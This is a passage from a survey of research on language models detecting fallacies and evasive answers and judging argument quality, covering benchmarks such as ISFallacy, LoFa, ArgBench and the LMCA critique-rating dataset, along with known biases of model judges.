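A good test of straw-man detection would include the opponent's own words. It would also need accurate summaries, or a program could get full marks by calling every paraphrase a straw man. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) labels both straw men and fair alternatives, but for a different task. Annotators see one sentence from a paper on language technology in which the writer prefers one option to another. They mark the rejected option as a straw man if no competent researcher would defend it, as with tuning a system on its test data. They don't compare it with anything an opponent said, so success at this task would not show that a model could catch S5. Two larger benchmarks discussed below, ISFallacy and LoFa, include straw men but no accurate summaries.

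There is less evidence on how well models recognise burden shifting and moving the goalposts. LOGIC puts both in one class, and no labelled articles were available to test Skeptik's flags, so neither provides a usable measure of how well models recognise these moves in a real exchange.

A better test of burden shifting could borrow from formal dialogue games, which record each player's commitments. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, gave a language model the rules of one such game. A player can assert a claim, ask whether it is true, challenge it ("Why P?") or withdraw a commitment to it. With a record of these moves, a program could check whether the person who made a claim had answered the challenges to it. De Wynter and Yuan used the rules to make the model a better debater rather than to test for burden shifting.

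### Evasive answers

Evasion has the best test of the five moves, because a reader can always compare the response with the question. Ordinary fallacy detection misses it, because a speaker who avoids making any claim offers no argument to examine.

*I Never Said That* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of 3,445 question-answer pairs from interviews with four US presidents, from George W. Bush to Joe Biden. In one pair, quoted in *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), the interviewer asks how something changes Finland's place in the world, and the president begins by explaining the context of an earlier remark. The reply might be a sensible answer to another question.

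*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition the same team ran on the task. Programs had to label each answer as a clear reply, a clear non-reply or ambivalent, and then choose among nine finer types, such as dodging, deflection, a partial answer and openly declining to answer. The new test set had 237 pairs.

TeleAI had the best macro-F1 on both the three broad labels (0.89) and the nine types (0.68). Its system identified the type first and derived the broad label from it, which did better than judging clarity directly. The runner-up on the broad labels used GPT-5.2 and rechecked its less confident answers, scoring 0.85. On the nine types, the runner-up scored 0.61 and the median was about 0.52.

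The scoring was somewhat lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it matched any annotator's label. In the original dataset, agreement between three annotators (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.97 for telling clear replies from clear non-replies, 0.71 for telling clear replies from ambivalent ones, and only 0.43 for telling answers that were too general from answers that were implicit. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that its system had the most difficulty separating ambivalent from clear replies, a distinction on which people also disagree.

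An evasive answer isn't necessarily eristic. A president who says he won't discuss military plans makes it clear that he isn't answering. A vague reply may come from caution, ignorance or a badly phrased question. Thomas and colleagues state that their labels don't show whether a speaker is honest or what they intended.

### Personal attacks

Much of the work on ad hominem concerns abuse, which is easier to label than irrelevance. In *Before Name-calling*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) trained a small neural network to distinguish online discussions that ended in a personal attack from those in which someone changed their mind. They examined 191 hostile threads that the network had identified, 77 that it had missed and 84 friendly threads that it had labelled hostile. If these were all its hits and errors, it identified 71% of the hostile threads, and 69% of the threads it labelled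 hostile were hostile.

The network learned mostly from comments that preceded the attack, so it was closer to predicting a quarrel than to judging whether someone's character was relevant. It would be little help with the spokesman in the example above, since a rude remark like "He has invented figures before" may be relevant and a polite one like "With respect, he has never run a council" may be irrelevant.

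Tone can mislead people as well. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, used language models to add emotional wording to fallacious arguments of five types, including ad hominem. People's F1 score for naming the fallacy was 14.5% lower on the rewritten arguments than on the originals. In a check on an earlier sample, the rewriting had preserved the faulty reasoning in 89% of cases, so changes to the reasoning could explain a little of the drop. Human labels for personal attacks may therefore partly reflect how heated the wording is.

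Habernal and colleagues measured hostility, and the interview labels describe how an answer relates to its question. None of these studies measures eristic intent, the intention to win at any cost. A speaker could have that intention while being courteous, or be angry without having it.

### Noticing a fallacy without being asked

Chatbot users seldom start by asking for a fallacy check. *Beyond Detection* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect fallacies without being asked. Its Chinese-language benchmark, ISFallacy, starts from 1,260 invented scenes, which GPT-4-Turbo drafted and people revised. In each scene, one character uses a fallacy: a straw man, ad hominem, red herring, false dilemma, faulty generalisation or appeal to emotion. Varying the characters' relationships and personalities expands the set to about 50,000 scenes.

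The FATE test framework has two stages. The model first plays a character who hears a fallacy and replies freely. An interviewer in the role of a close friend then asks whether the character would go along with the other person's suggestion, and why. The model counts as aware of the fallacy if it says there is one, names it or explains what is wrong with the reasoning. For instance, a buyer who hears that ten customers love a new apple might reply that ten people can't represent the whole market. GPT-4-Turbo marked the replies, and its marks agreed well with human ones on 1,200 samples (kappa 0.83).

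The table compares this with the share of fallacies each model recognised when asked directly.

| Model | Asked directly | Free reply | After the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70% | 12% | 21% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 94% | 19% | 27% |
| GLM-4 | 59% | 14% | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86% | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 36% | 53% |

On average, the models recognised about 80% of the fallacies when asked directly, but showed awareness of only 22% in their free replies and 34% by the end of the interview. Niu and colleagues report the result for direct questions as an average F1 of 88.5%. Their F1 figures match what the shares in the table would give if every test item were fallacious. A model that always answered "fallacious" would then score 100%, so the figures don't measure how often models call sound arguments fallacious.

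After the interview, four of the models had detected 22% to 38% of straw men, 20% to 30% of ad hominem attacks and 13% to 34% of red herrings. They did better on false dilemmas, detecting 39% to 58%. A false dilemma is often visible in one sentence ("either we ban cars or we choke"), while a straw man or red herring has to be compared with what came before. This could explain part of the difference, though the models did worst on appeals to emotion, which need no such comparison.

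Some of the gap between detection and awareness is probably due to politeness. People don't usually point out a friend's fallacies in conversation, and a model playing a friend may stay quiet for the same reason. The same four models noticed more fallacies in scenes of conflict (28% to 51%) than in scenes where the characters were seeking a compromise (15% to 26%). The model can speak more freely in the interview, but it is still playing a character. When the researchers made GPT-4-Turbo's character insecure, its final score fell from 27% to 5%, but it may have missed the fallacy only because it was staying in character.

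Making the character critical raised the score to 60%. That suggests an easy way to improve a debating tutor, but ISFallacy contains no sound arguments, so we can't tell how often the critical character would also object to a good one. The models are also old. The newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025 and was clearly the best of the five.

A model can also reach the right decision without identifying the fallacy. In one scene, a character proposes teaching philosophy in high schools. Another replies that it is hard to trust the view of someone with no systematic training in philosophy. The model, playing the first character, maintains the proposal and repeats its advantages, but does not point out that the reply addressed the speaker's education rather than the proposal.

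*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) describes a similar test for simulated judges. GPT-4o writes an advocate's reply with a deliberate error, such as a misstated precedent or a claim that contradicts the known facts, and another model decides whether the judge catches it in the next question. Each error comes with a human-reviewed explanation, so the judge has to find that particular mistake.

### Holding out against a bad argument

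*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures whether fallacies change a model's answers, which is separate from whether the model notices them. It uses LoFa, a benchmark built on 1,952 factual questions. The model first answers a question. If it answers correctly, it then sees a false claim with no supporting argument, such as that silicon is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust. If it doesn't accept the claim, it sees up to three rounds of fallacious argument for it, for instance that sand is mostly silicon dioxide and so silicon must be the most common element.

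The table shows the models' resistance, meaning how often their answers to one set of 488 questions had not turned wrong after three rounds. An answer of "unsure" counts as resistance.

| Model | Straw man | Ad hominem | Red herring | All ten fallacy types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 60% | 61% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 80% | 81% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46% | 82% | 90% | 70% |
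| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 37% | 44% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 61% | 70% | 85% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 91% | 97% | 90% |

Straw men swayed every model more often than personal attacks or red herrings did. The larger Llama models resisted better than the smaller ones. The question set in the table was hard for GPT-4, which resisted 77% to 91% of straw men on the other three sets. Prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to straw men by 13 percentage points on the set in the table.

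The fallacies may not fully explain these changed answers. The program that generated each argument first received invented facts supporting the false claim, so a model that changed its answer might have relied on false evidence rather than been swayed by the fallacious reasoning. Testing the model on the bare claim first doesn't rule this out, because the bare claim doesn't include the invented facts. An unchanged answer is just as ambiguous, because a model that has reliably learned that oxygen is the most common element can ignore the argument without finding its flaw.

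LoFa's results would also transfer poorly to the column. A model could not have memorised an answer to whether the council should close the old town, so it would have to examine the argument itself.

### Debating well and judging debates

De Wynter and Yuan's study included 51 debates on subjects from cannabis laws to whether cats are better than dogs. A person argued with a model in 38 of them, and two models argued with each other in the rest. Among people who debated GPT-4 Turbo equipped with the rules of the dialogue game, 11% said they had changed their minds, compared with 3% of those who debated ordinary ChatGPT. Fifteen other people listened to the debates as audio. The five who didn't know that AI was involved reported a change of view 62% of the time, while the groups that knew did so about 34% of the time. These percentages are only a rough guide because each group had just five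 people.

Four other models then judged the transcripts: GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 MoE and DeepSeek-R1. They answered the same questions as five professional annotators, such as whether the reasons were relevant and whether a speaker had dealt with the counterarguments. The annotators' average agreement with one another was 0.86 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.0 to 0.6. On the question about counterarguments, the closest to the fault in S5, Phi-3.5's agreement was no better than chance.

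Picking a winner was harder for both the annotators and the models. The annotators' agreement was only 0.41, so a model that disagreed with their verdict was not necessarily wrong. But the models' verdicts matched their own marks less often than the annotators' did. The speaker with the higher total won in 73% of the annotators' verdicts and in an average of 55% of the models'. The annotators called 24% of the debates a draw, while no model called more than 4% a draw.

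De Wynter and Yuan conclude that language models can debate persuasively without understanding the dialogue. Different models did the debating and the judging, so the study doesn't show that any single model can debate well but not judge debates. It still gives a reason not to treat skill at debating as evidence of skill at assessing debates. A model could learn to use a straw man effectively from the many examples in its training text without learning to check a summary of an argument against the original.

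### The risk of a wrong accusation

Calling a move eristic attributes a motive to the speaker. *Dialectic And Eristic* quotes the historian Theodor Gomperz's remark that "Nobody ever called himself an Eristic." Researchers therefore can't expect speakers to confirm the label, and annotators have to infer the motive from behaviour that often has an innocent explanation.

The columnist may have misread the shopkeepers' letter or meant S5 as a joke. S6 could be a careless way of saying that no one had given a good reason. Even refusing to give in to a strong objection can be reasonable. Schopenhauer observed that people keep defending a position in the hope that a better argument will occur to them, and sometimes one does. *Dialectic And Eristic* gives the example of defenders who refuse to accept a conviction and eventually find new evidence.

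A wrong accusation also damages the discussion. If the shopkeepers replied that the columnist only wanted to win, they would be attacking the columnist instead of defending their point about deliveries, and the columnist could fairly call that an ad hominem. Habernal and colleagues found that their network associated accusations of fallacy, among other features, with threads heading for a personal attack. The association doesn't prove that such accusations cause quarrels, but it gives a chatbot good reason to be careful about making them.

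A program can avoid most of this by reporting the mismatch and leaving out the motive. Anyone can check a statement such as "In S4 the shopkeepers are worried about deliveries; in S5 they want motorists to rule every street", and it gives the columnist a chance to correct the mistake. The columnist's response is better evidence of intent than S5 alone. If the shopkeepers write in to say that they asked only for deliveries, and the columnist prints S5 again the following week, an honest misreading is much less plausible.

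## Rating and ranking the quality of single arguments

An editor with room for one letter about the closure has to decide which is best, and a list of each letter's faults is not enough for that. The soundest letter may not be the most moving or the most useful to the debate. Researchers have given models the same task, mostly with arguments of a few sentences from debate websites. A later section covers essay scoring and debate judging, which raise further problems.

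### Three kinds of quality

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed theories of argument and sorted their standards into three groups:

- *Logical quality*, or cogency, is Johnson and Blair's test: the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it.
- *Rhetorical quality*, or effectiveness, is the power to persuade an audience. Its parts are credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate language and a good order of points.
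- *Dialectical quality*, or reasonableness, is how far an argument helps to settle the disagreement. The audience should accept it as a proper contribution, it should bring agreement closer, and it should answer enough of the objections.

The three groups, their eleven parts and a score for overall quality make 15 dimensions. Two invented letters show how much a text's scores can differ between the groups.

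> Letter A: Last week 200 vans made deliveries in the old town, and 180 of them had left by ten o'clock. If the closure starts at ten each day, most deliveries can go on as before.
>
> Letter B: My daughter has coughed through every winter of her life. Must she cough through another so that someone can park outside the bakery?

Letter A is dull, so it scores low on emotional appeal. But a week's count is fair evidence for its modest conclusion, and it addresses the shopkeepers' worry about deliveries. Letter B is more moving and scores high on rhetorical quality. But it gives no reason to think traffic causes the cough, and it describes its opponents as people who want to park near the bakery, so its logical and dialectical scores should be low.

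Three experts scored 320 debate posts from 1 to 3 on all 15 dimensions. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports that their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was lowest for emotional appeal, at 0.26, and highest for overall quality, at 0.51, although the more specific dimensions were meant to make the task clearer.

### What "convincing" measures

Larger datasets usually come from crowd workers, who are paid small amounts to do short tasks online. In one widely used collection, by Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych, workers compared over 16,000 pairs of arguments and chose the more convincing one. Their choices reflect an argument's effect on its reader. Letter B might convince a parent and annoy a motorist, although its logic is the same for both. A 2024 survey by Wachsmuth and colleagues cites two studies, one of personality and one of political and religious beliefs, which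 indicate that the audience often affects persuasion more than the wording does.

Crowd preferences still correlate fairly well with expert scores. *Argumentation Quality Assessment* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) compared the two on 736 pairs of posts. Kendall's tau between the workers' preferences and the experts' scores was 0.64 for overall quality, 0.63 for reasonableness, and 0.59 for both cogency and effectiveness. Because these values are so close, a worker's preference tells us almost nothing about which kind of quality the worker was responding to.

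The workers' reasons don't settle the matter either. In 536 of the 736 pairs, the label for their reason was that the preferred argument had more details, facts or examples, or better reasoning. That label covers both letter A's evidence and a long list of irrelevant facts. In one pair, on whether the common good matters more than personal pursuits, one post argued for the common good by naming people honoured for advancing it, including Thomas Edison and Martin Luther King. The other said that it is better to give than to receive. Workers found the first more convincing and called it more credible and better thought through. It is more detailed, but the fact that people are honoured for serving the common good doesn't show that it matters more than personal pursuits.

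Other crowd datasets may lean further towards rhetoric. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) reports that, in a check on 100 arguments, crowd ratings of overall quality correlated most strongly with effectiveness. The wording of the question can encourage this. For a dataset of about 14,000 argument pairs by Assaf Toledo and colleagues, workers were asked which argument most people would prefer for supporting or contesting a position. A worker who thought argument A was better but expected most people to prefer argument B would have to answer B.

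### Scores or comparisons

*Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons to avoid absolute scores. Raters seldom treat the steps on a scale as equal, so averaging their scores may not be valid, and raters without training are often unsure which score to give. A strict editor might give a letter a 3 where a generous one would give it a 5, but both can agree that it is better than another letter.

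Researchers often turn such comparisons into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every argument a strength, a positive number γ, and assumes that

P(A is preferred to B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B).

If raters prefer A to B in three comparisons out of four, the left side is 3/4, and A's estimated strength is three times B's. If they also prefer B to a third letter, C, in two comparisons out of three, B's estimated strength is twice C's, and A's is six times C's. The model predicts that raters would choose A over C six times in seven, even if nobody has compared those two. With many comparisons, a program searches for the set of strengths that makes all the observed choices most probable.

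The model assumes that a single scale can explain every choice. But raters might prefer A to B for its logic, B to C for its emotional appeal and C to A for its fairness, each time by three to one. The model then assigns all three the same strength and wrongly predicts an even split for every pair. The strengths are also only relative. If all the letters are bad, one will still come first, so an editor who wants to know whether any letter is worth printing needs an absolute standard as well.

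The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since 32 arguments make 496 pairs. Gienapp and colleagues sampled the pairs and report using up to 93% fewer judgements than the full set, which had five per pair, with a ranking that correlated 0.82 with the full one. Most of the reduction came from asking one person about each pair instead of five, which by itself cut the judgements by 80% and gave a correlation of 0.95. Using one judgement per pair saves work when building a ranking, but it leaves no way to measure how often people would have disagreed about a pair.

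### Twelve open models as judges

Gienapp and colleagues used this method to build a corpus of 1,271 arguments from debate portals on 20 topics. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, May 2026) used this corpus to test 12 models with 7 to 104 billion parameters. All 12 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. For each of 13,952 pairs of arguments, the models had to say which argument was logically, rhetorically or dialectically stronger, answering "A", "B" or "Tie".

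The researchers tried three prompts. One contained only the question, one added three clear-cut examples from the same topic, and one defined the parts of each kind of quality and told the model to think through those parts before answering. Each model judged every pair three times, and the researchers used the majority answer.

Llama 3.3 70B with examples did best. The table shows how often its answers matched the human rater's, compared with two simple baselines.

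| Kind of quality | Llama 3.3 70B with examples | Always answering "A" | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 53.0% | 48.3% | 35.6% |
| Rhetorical | 52.8% | 45.6% | 35.7% |
| Dialectical | 53.0% | 46.8% | 36.1% |

The reference answers came from crowd workers, not experts, and only one worker judged each pair. Some of the answers counted as model errors are therefore probably the worker's mistakes, but the number is unknown.

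Ocampo and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.49, which they call moderate. They report 0.29 for random answers and 0.43 for always giving the most common answer. Under the usual formula for Cohen's kappa, both should be about 0, so the 0.49 can't be on that scale. Workers chose "A" in about 47% of pairs and "B" in about 40%. If the model used the three answers about as often as the workers did, 53% agreement would give an ordinary kappa of only about 0.2.

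The model's rankings look better than its individual comparisons. Their Spearman correlation with the human rankings was 0.46 to 0.49 across the three kinds of quality, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 for always answering "A". Each argument appears in about 22 comparisons, so random errors partly cancel out. A model like this could help an editor put many letters in rough order, but it isn't reliable enough to choose between two of them.

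The prompt made little difference to the best model, which agreed with the workers on 52.3% of pairs when given the question alone and 52.4% when given the definitions. In their 2024 survey, Wachsmuth and colleagues argued that models would assess arguments more reliably if researchers systematically taught them theories of argument. These results suggest that putting the definitions in the prompt is not enough, though Wachsmuth and colleagues meant more thorough teaching than this.

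Llama's nearly identical scores for the three kinds of quality might mean that all three are equally hard to judge. Alternatively, the model and the workers may each have based all three ratings on one general impression. Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge that a model might mistake confident phrasing for good logic, and their prompt had no instruction to ignore the other two kinds of quality when rating one.

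Most models were very consistent from one run to the next. The main exceptions, when given examples, were Mistral 22B, which gave the same answer in all three runs for only 35% of pairs, and Mixtral 8x22B, which did so for 47%. But consistent models were not necessarily accurate. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral gave identical answers every time, yet when given only the question, it agreed with the workers on just 27% of pairs, which is worse than random.

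### ArgBench

*ArgBench*, published in April 2026, is much broader, with 46 tasks built from 33 datasets. The tasks fall into five groups: mining, perspective (such as recognising which side an argument is on), quality, reasoning (fallacies, schemes and missing warrants) and generation. The paper tests ten open-weight models and GPT-4.1, giving each model the task alone, with four random examples, or with an instruction to think step by step.

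The table gives the average macro-F1 for some of the results. It leaves out generation, which has a different measure.

| Model and prompt | Mining | Perspective | Quality | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, task alone | 0.536 | 0.607 | 0.440 | 0.556 |
| GPT-4.1, examples | 0.597 | 0.664 | 0.477 | 0.560 |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 0.542 | 0.603 | 0.436 | 0.465 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, examples | 0.527 | 0.620 | 0.418 | 0.526 |
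| Qwen3 32B, examples | 0.501 | 0.588 | 0.422 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3 4B, examples | 0.406 | 0.494 | 0.367 | 0.380 |

The ArgBench team concludes that judging argument quality is the hardest skill for these models, and comparing the scores with random guessing supports this more strongly than the raw scores do. Of the nine quality tasks, five have two possible answers, three have three and one has six, so random guessing would average up to about 0.41. On the five reasoning tasks, it would average about 0.24. GPT-4.1's best score is only about 0.07 above guessing on quality, compared with about 0.32 above it on reasoning.

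Increasing model size also helped least on quality. Given the task alone, the larger Qwen3 beat the smaller one by 0.062, and the larger Mistral did slightly worse than the smaller one. On reasoning, models with at least four times as many parameters beat the smaller ones by 0.066 to 0.148. This difference would be expected if quality labels partly reflect the tastes of particular raters, since a larger model has no better way to predict those tastes.

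Step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4.1's reasoning score from 0.556 to 0.465. In the error analysis, models struggled with emotional language and often failed to follow the instructions. Qwen3 32B didn't finish its reasoning on 78% of the items. Part of the loss therefore came from failing to give an answer in the right form rather than from judging arguments badly. The step-by-step prompt improved quality scores for nine of the eleven models, but not for GPT-4.1.

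Training had mixed effects. In one quality task, models rate arguments from the experts' 2017 corpus as low, medium or high in quality. GPT-4.1 scored 0.504 without extra training. DeepSeek-R1 32B scored 0.513 after training on this task, but 0.562 after training on all the other tasks. This may mean that skill in judging arguments carries over from related tasks. However, the corpus has only 320 arguments, so a few test items could account for the difference.

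For generation tasks, a program measures how similar a model's text is to a reference text, and nearly all scores fall between 0.79 and 0.87. Human raters saw larger differences when they scored counterarguments from four trained models on a five-point scale. The best model averaged only 2.67 for relevance.

ArgBench has several limits. The newest models tested, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, came out in April 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Most inputs are only a claim, a pair of sentences or a single argument. Most labels date from before large language models, and some tasks had to be simplified to fit the common format. Exact matching of text spans lowers the scores for argument mining and for one of the fallacy tasks, but it doesn't explain the low scores on the quality tasks, none of which requires a span.

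### From GPT-3.5 to newer models

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of models as quality raters. It used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 to score the arguments in the same expert corpus on all 15 dimensions. PaLM 2's scores barely changed between runs (alpha up to 0.99), while the three experts agreed much less with one another (alpha 0.40).

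The comparison with experts used only arguments that all three experts had scored the same, which left between 53 and 136 of the 304 arguments, depending on the dimension. On these easier cases, PaLM 2's agreement with the experts reached 0.71 on whether an argument uses appropriate language and on whether it helps people reach agreement. GPT-3.5's agreement with the experts was below zero on both kinds of sufficiency, which are whether the premises are enough for the conclusion and whether the argument answers enough objections. People also find the second kind hard to judge. When Wachsmuth and colleagues had crowd workers repeat the experts' work in 2017, the workers' average scores on that dimension had an alpha of −0.17 with the experts' scores.

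Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found that adding one PaLM 2 rating to the experts' ratings lowered alpha from 0.40 to 0.37, while adding five raised it to 0.50. They recommend using PaLM 2 as an additional rater because of this rise, but the five ratings were near-copies of one another and so raised alpha whether or not they were right.

Open models have improved a good deal since that study, in which the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 couldn't follow the instructions and the 13-billion version gave seemingly random scores. Researchers have also moved from a few hundred scored arguments to thousands of comparisons. The results are less encouraging than the models' progress would suggest. GPT-4.1 scored 0.504 on the experts' corpus, where guessing would score about 0.33.

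There is little evidence on still newer models. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) covers GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on legal arguments, and includes rankings by human experts. GPT-5.1's arguments won 66% of the time and Gemini's 33% in one set of head-to-head comparisons, and 59% and 48% in another. These figures measure how well the models write arguments, and a model that writes strong legal arguments may still judge them poorly. A later section covers newer models' ratings of philosophical critiques.

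### Length, order and positive labels

Model judges often prefer the longer of two texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of news articles, and the longer one won about 74% of the decided pairs, although it was only about 13 or 14 words longer on average. The judges were not comparing arguments, and the longer summaries may have been better.

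*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two explanations. Five judges compared ordinary answers with versions padded with filler, and complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. A judge that chose by length alone would pick the longer text both times. Claude chose the complete answer over the cut version in 96% of pairs but tended to reject padded answers, so a preference for length isn't inevitable. An equivalent test for arguments could add irrelevant facts about the town's history to letter A and check whether its score goes up.

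Human labels can also have a length bias. Wachsmuth et al. (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, found one in the expert corpus, so a model that closely matches the experts' ratings may also favour longer arguments. Length can also affect a judge's accuracy without making it favour longer texts. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), Llama models with a plain prompt did best on short arguments and worse on long ones. Prompting with both examples and step-by-step reasoning removed most of the difference.

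The order of the two arguments can also affect a model's answer. Olmo2 7B and Mistral 22B, two of the models that Ocampo and colleagues tested, answered "B", the second argument, too often. When given examples, Olmo2 agreed with the workers on 45% of pairs, not far below the best model's 53%. But its ranking of the arguments correlated slightly negatively with the human ranking, because many of its answers depended on which argument came second.

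*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the effect of order at up to 10 to 15 percentage points and recommends judging every pair in both orders. If a model prefers letter A in one order and letter B in the other, the pair counts as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and can leave many ties, but a tie is better than a verdict that depends on which letter came first.

Some models are also biased toward positive labels. In ArgBench, Mistral 22B tended to answer "better" instead of "worse" when ranking arguments. On a two-way task with balanced labels, a model that always gives the same answer has a macro-F1 of 0.33, which is lower than guessing. This could explain why Mistral's quality score with examples was only 0.311. Swapping the order of two arguments also exposes this bias, because a model that answers "better" both times contradicts itself.

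### Is there a correct score?

All these studies treat some human answer as correct. But if an argument's quality depends partly on the reader, no single score is correct, and a difference between a model's rating and the human average may reflect taste rather than error. The low agreement between experts supports this objection, at least for judgements that nobody can settle by checking the text.

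Researchers who call themselves perspectivists respond by keeping the disagreement in the data. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) describes models that learn from each rater's own labels or predict the distribution of labels. Such a model might predict that 60% of readers would rate letter B highly and 30% poorly, which gives an editor more information than an average in the middle of the scale. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found 103 datasets on argument quality, but only 24 keep the individual ratings needed to train such models.

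These models also work least well for readers with unusual views, whom they are meant to include. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several types of model on a large collection of datasets with graded ratings and found that the models predicted raters better when those raters tended to agree with others. An average already represents such raters fairly well, so the models are less useful for them.

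An explicit rubric narrows what a rater has to judge. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses GPT-4o to score, from 1 to 5, how well a response's reasoning supports its recommendation. The rubric follows Toulmin's parts of an argument, covers whether the response deals with the main trade-offs, and instructs the judge to ignore which side the response takes. Two raters who use this rubric at least know what they disagree about. They still have to judge how much support is enough, and choosing Toulmin's standard over the others was also a judgement.

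If raters score logic, rhetoric and dialectic separately, they don't have to choose between one argument's evidence and another's feeling. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) applied this approach to 5,285 arguments from three kinds of writing. It helps only if raters can tell the dimensions apart, and Wachsmuth and colleagues found in 2017 that some were hard to separate in practice. For example, when crowd workers said that an argument didn't address the topic, experts' scores for local and global relevance matched that complaint equally well.

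An overall ranking still requires combining the scores, and the result depends on the rule. Gienapp and colleagues square the three scores, add the squares and take the square root. Under that rule, an argument with scores of 5, 1 and 1 ties with one that scores 3 on everything, since the squares add up to 27 in both cases. A plain average would put the second argument well ahead. An editor who cares most about answering the shopkeepers would do better to rank the letters by their dialectical scores alone.

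## Agreement with experts on philosophical and AI-safety arguments

Two editors may agree on every fact about two letters but rank them differently because they disagree about what makes a letter good. Asking how much of a text's argument a particular objection refutes leaves less room for this kind of disagreement. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected texts and objections to them, and rated the objections by hand. The dataset is now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation).

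### Judging an objection without knowing the answer

LMCA is about conceptual questions, such as whether humans have free will. These questions have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, but people can still make progress on them by weighing arguments. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, because scientists can test it. A benchmark can't grade models on their conclusions about conceptual questions, because nobody can mark those conclusions right or wrong.

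Objections are easier to grade. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall, and Bob raises two objections. The first is that our intuitions about some cases, such as diverting a runaway trolley, seem to depend on more than consequences. The second is that the theory has problems if the amounts of good are infinite. People who will never agree about utilitarianism can agree that the first objection is more central and that the second is harder to rebut. If Alice had said she was only talking about finite amounts, they could also agree that the second objection hardly matters.

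Cooper and colleagues concede they can't give a theoretical justification for this. Their evidence is that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach those arguments.

The 2025 version of the dataset has 951 critiques of 442 position texts. The subjects include AI safety, ethics, politics, the philosophy of mind and decision theory (the study of rational choice). Books are the largest source, with 168 texts, and 108 come from magazines, blogs and forums. A few come from collections of competitive debates, including DebateBench. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Rating one critique of a short text took 5 to 15 minutes on average, far longer than a crowd worker usually spends on a pair of arguments.

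### The seven ratings

Each rating runs from 0 to 1:

- *Centrality:* how much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false.
- *Strength:* how far the critique refutes those claims.
- *Correctness:* what share of the critique is true.
- *Clarity:* how precisely a careful reader can pin down what the critique is arguing.
- *Dead weight:* how much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument.
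- *Single issue:* whether the critique sticks to one point.
- *Overall:* how good the critique is, starting from centrality times strength and adjusting for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

Suppose the column is the position text and the critique is "S6 is false, because the shopkeepers gave a reason in S4." One rater could take S6 as the target. The critique refutes S6 completely, so its strength is 1, but S2 and S3 still support the closure, so the centrality might be 0.3. A second rater could take the conclusion in S7 as the target, which makes the centrality 1 and the strength only 0.3. Neither rater has made a mistake, and the product is 0.3 both times.

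Cooper and colleagues met this ambiguity so often that they stopped reconciling the two ratings separately and use only their product, both to compare raters and to score models. A product of 0.3 means that a reader who had found the column wholly convincing should become 30% less confident in it.

Several of the rubric's rules are stricter than an ordinary reader would be. A critique that says only that a car ban could have drawbacks gets no credit for strength, because anyone who proposes a ban already knows that policies have drawbacks. Raters call such a point "priced in". The claim "Most traffic engineers oppose bans" also gets no credit for strength, although a user of argumentation schemes might accept it as an argument from expert opinion. If the position text is ambiguous, the rater should give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. This resembles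 applying the principle of charity to the text under attack.

Adding bad arguments to a good one lowers the rating for correctness but normally doesn't change the product. A critique that makes one decisive point and nine worthless ones still refutes the column.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position text claims to close the is-ought gap. This is the thesis, usually traced to David Hume, that premises about what is the case never establish by themselves what anyone ought to do. The text argues:

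1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The inference is valid. The text describes both premises as purely factual, since the first is about what somebody believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

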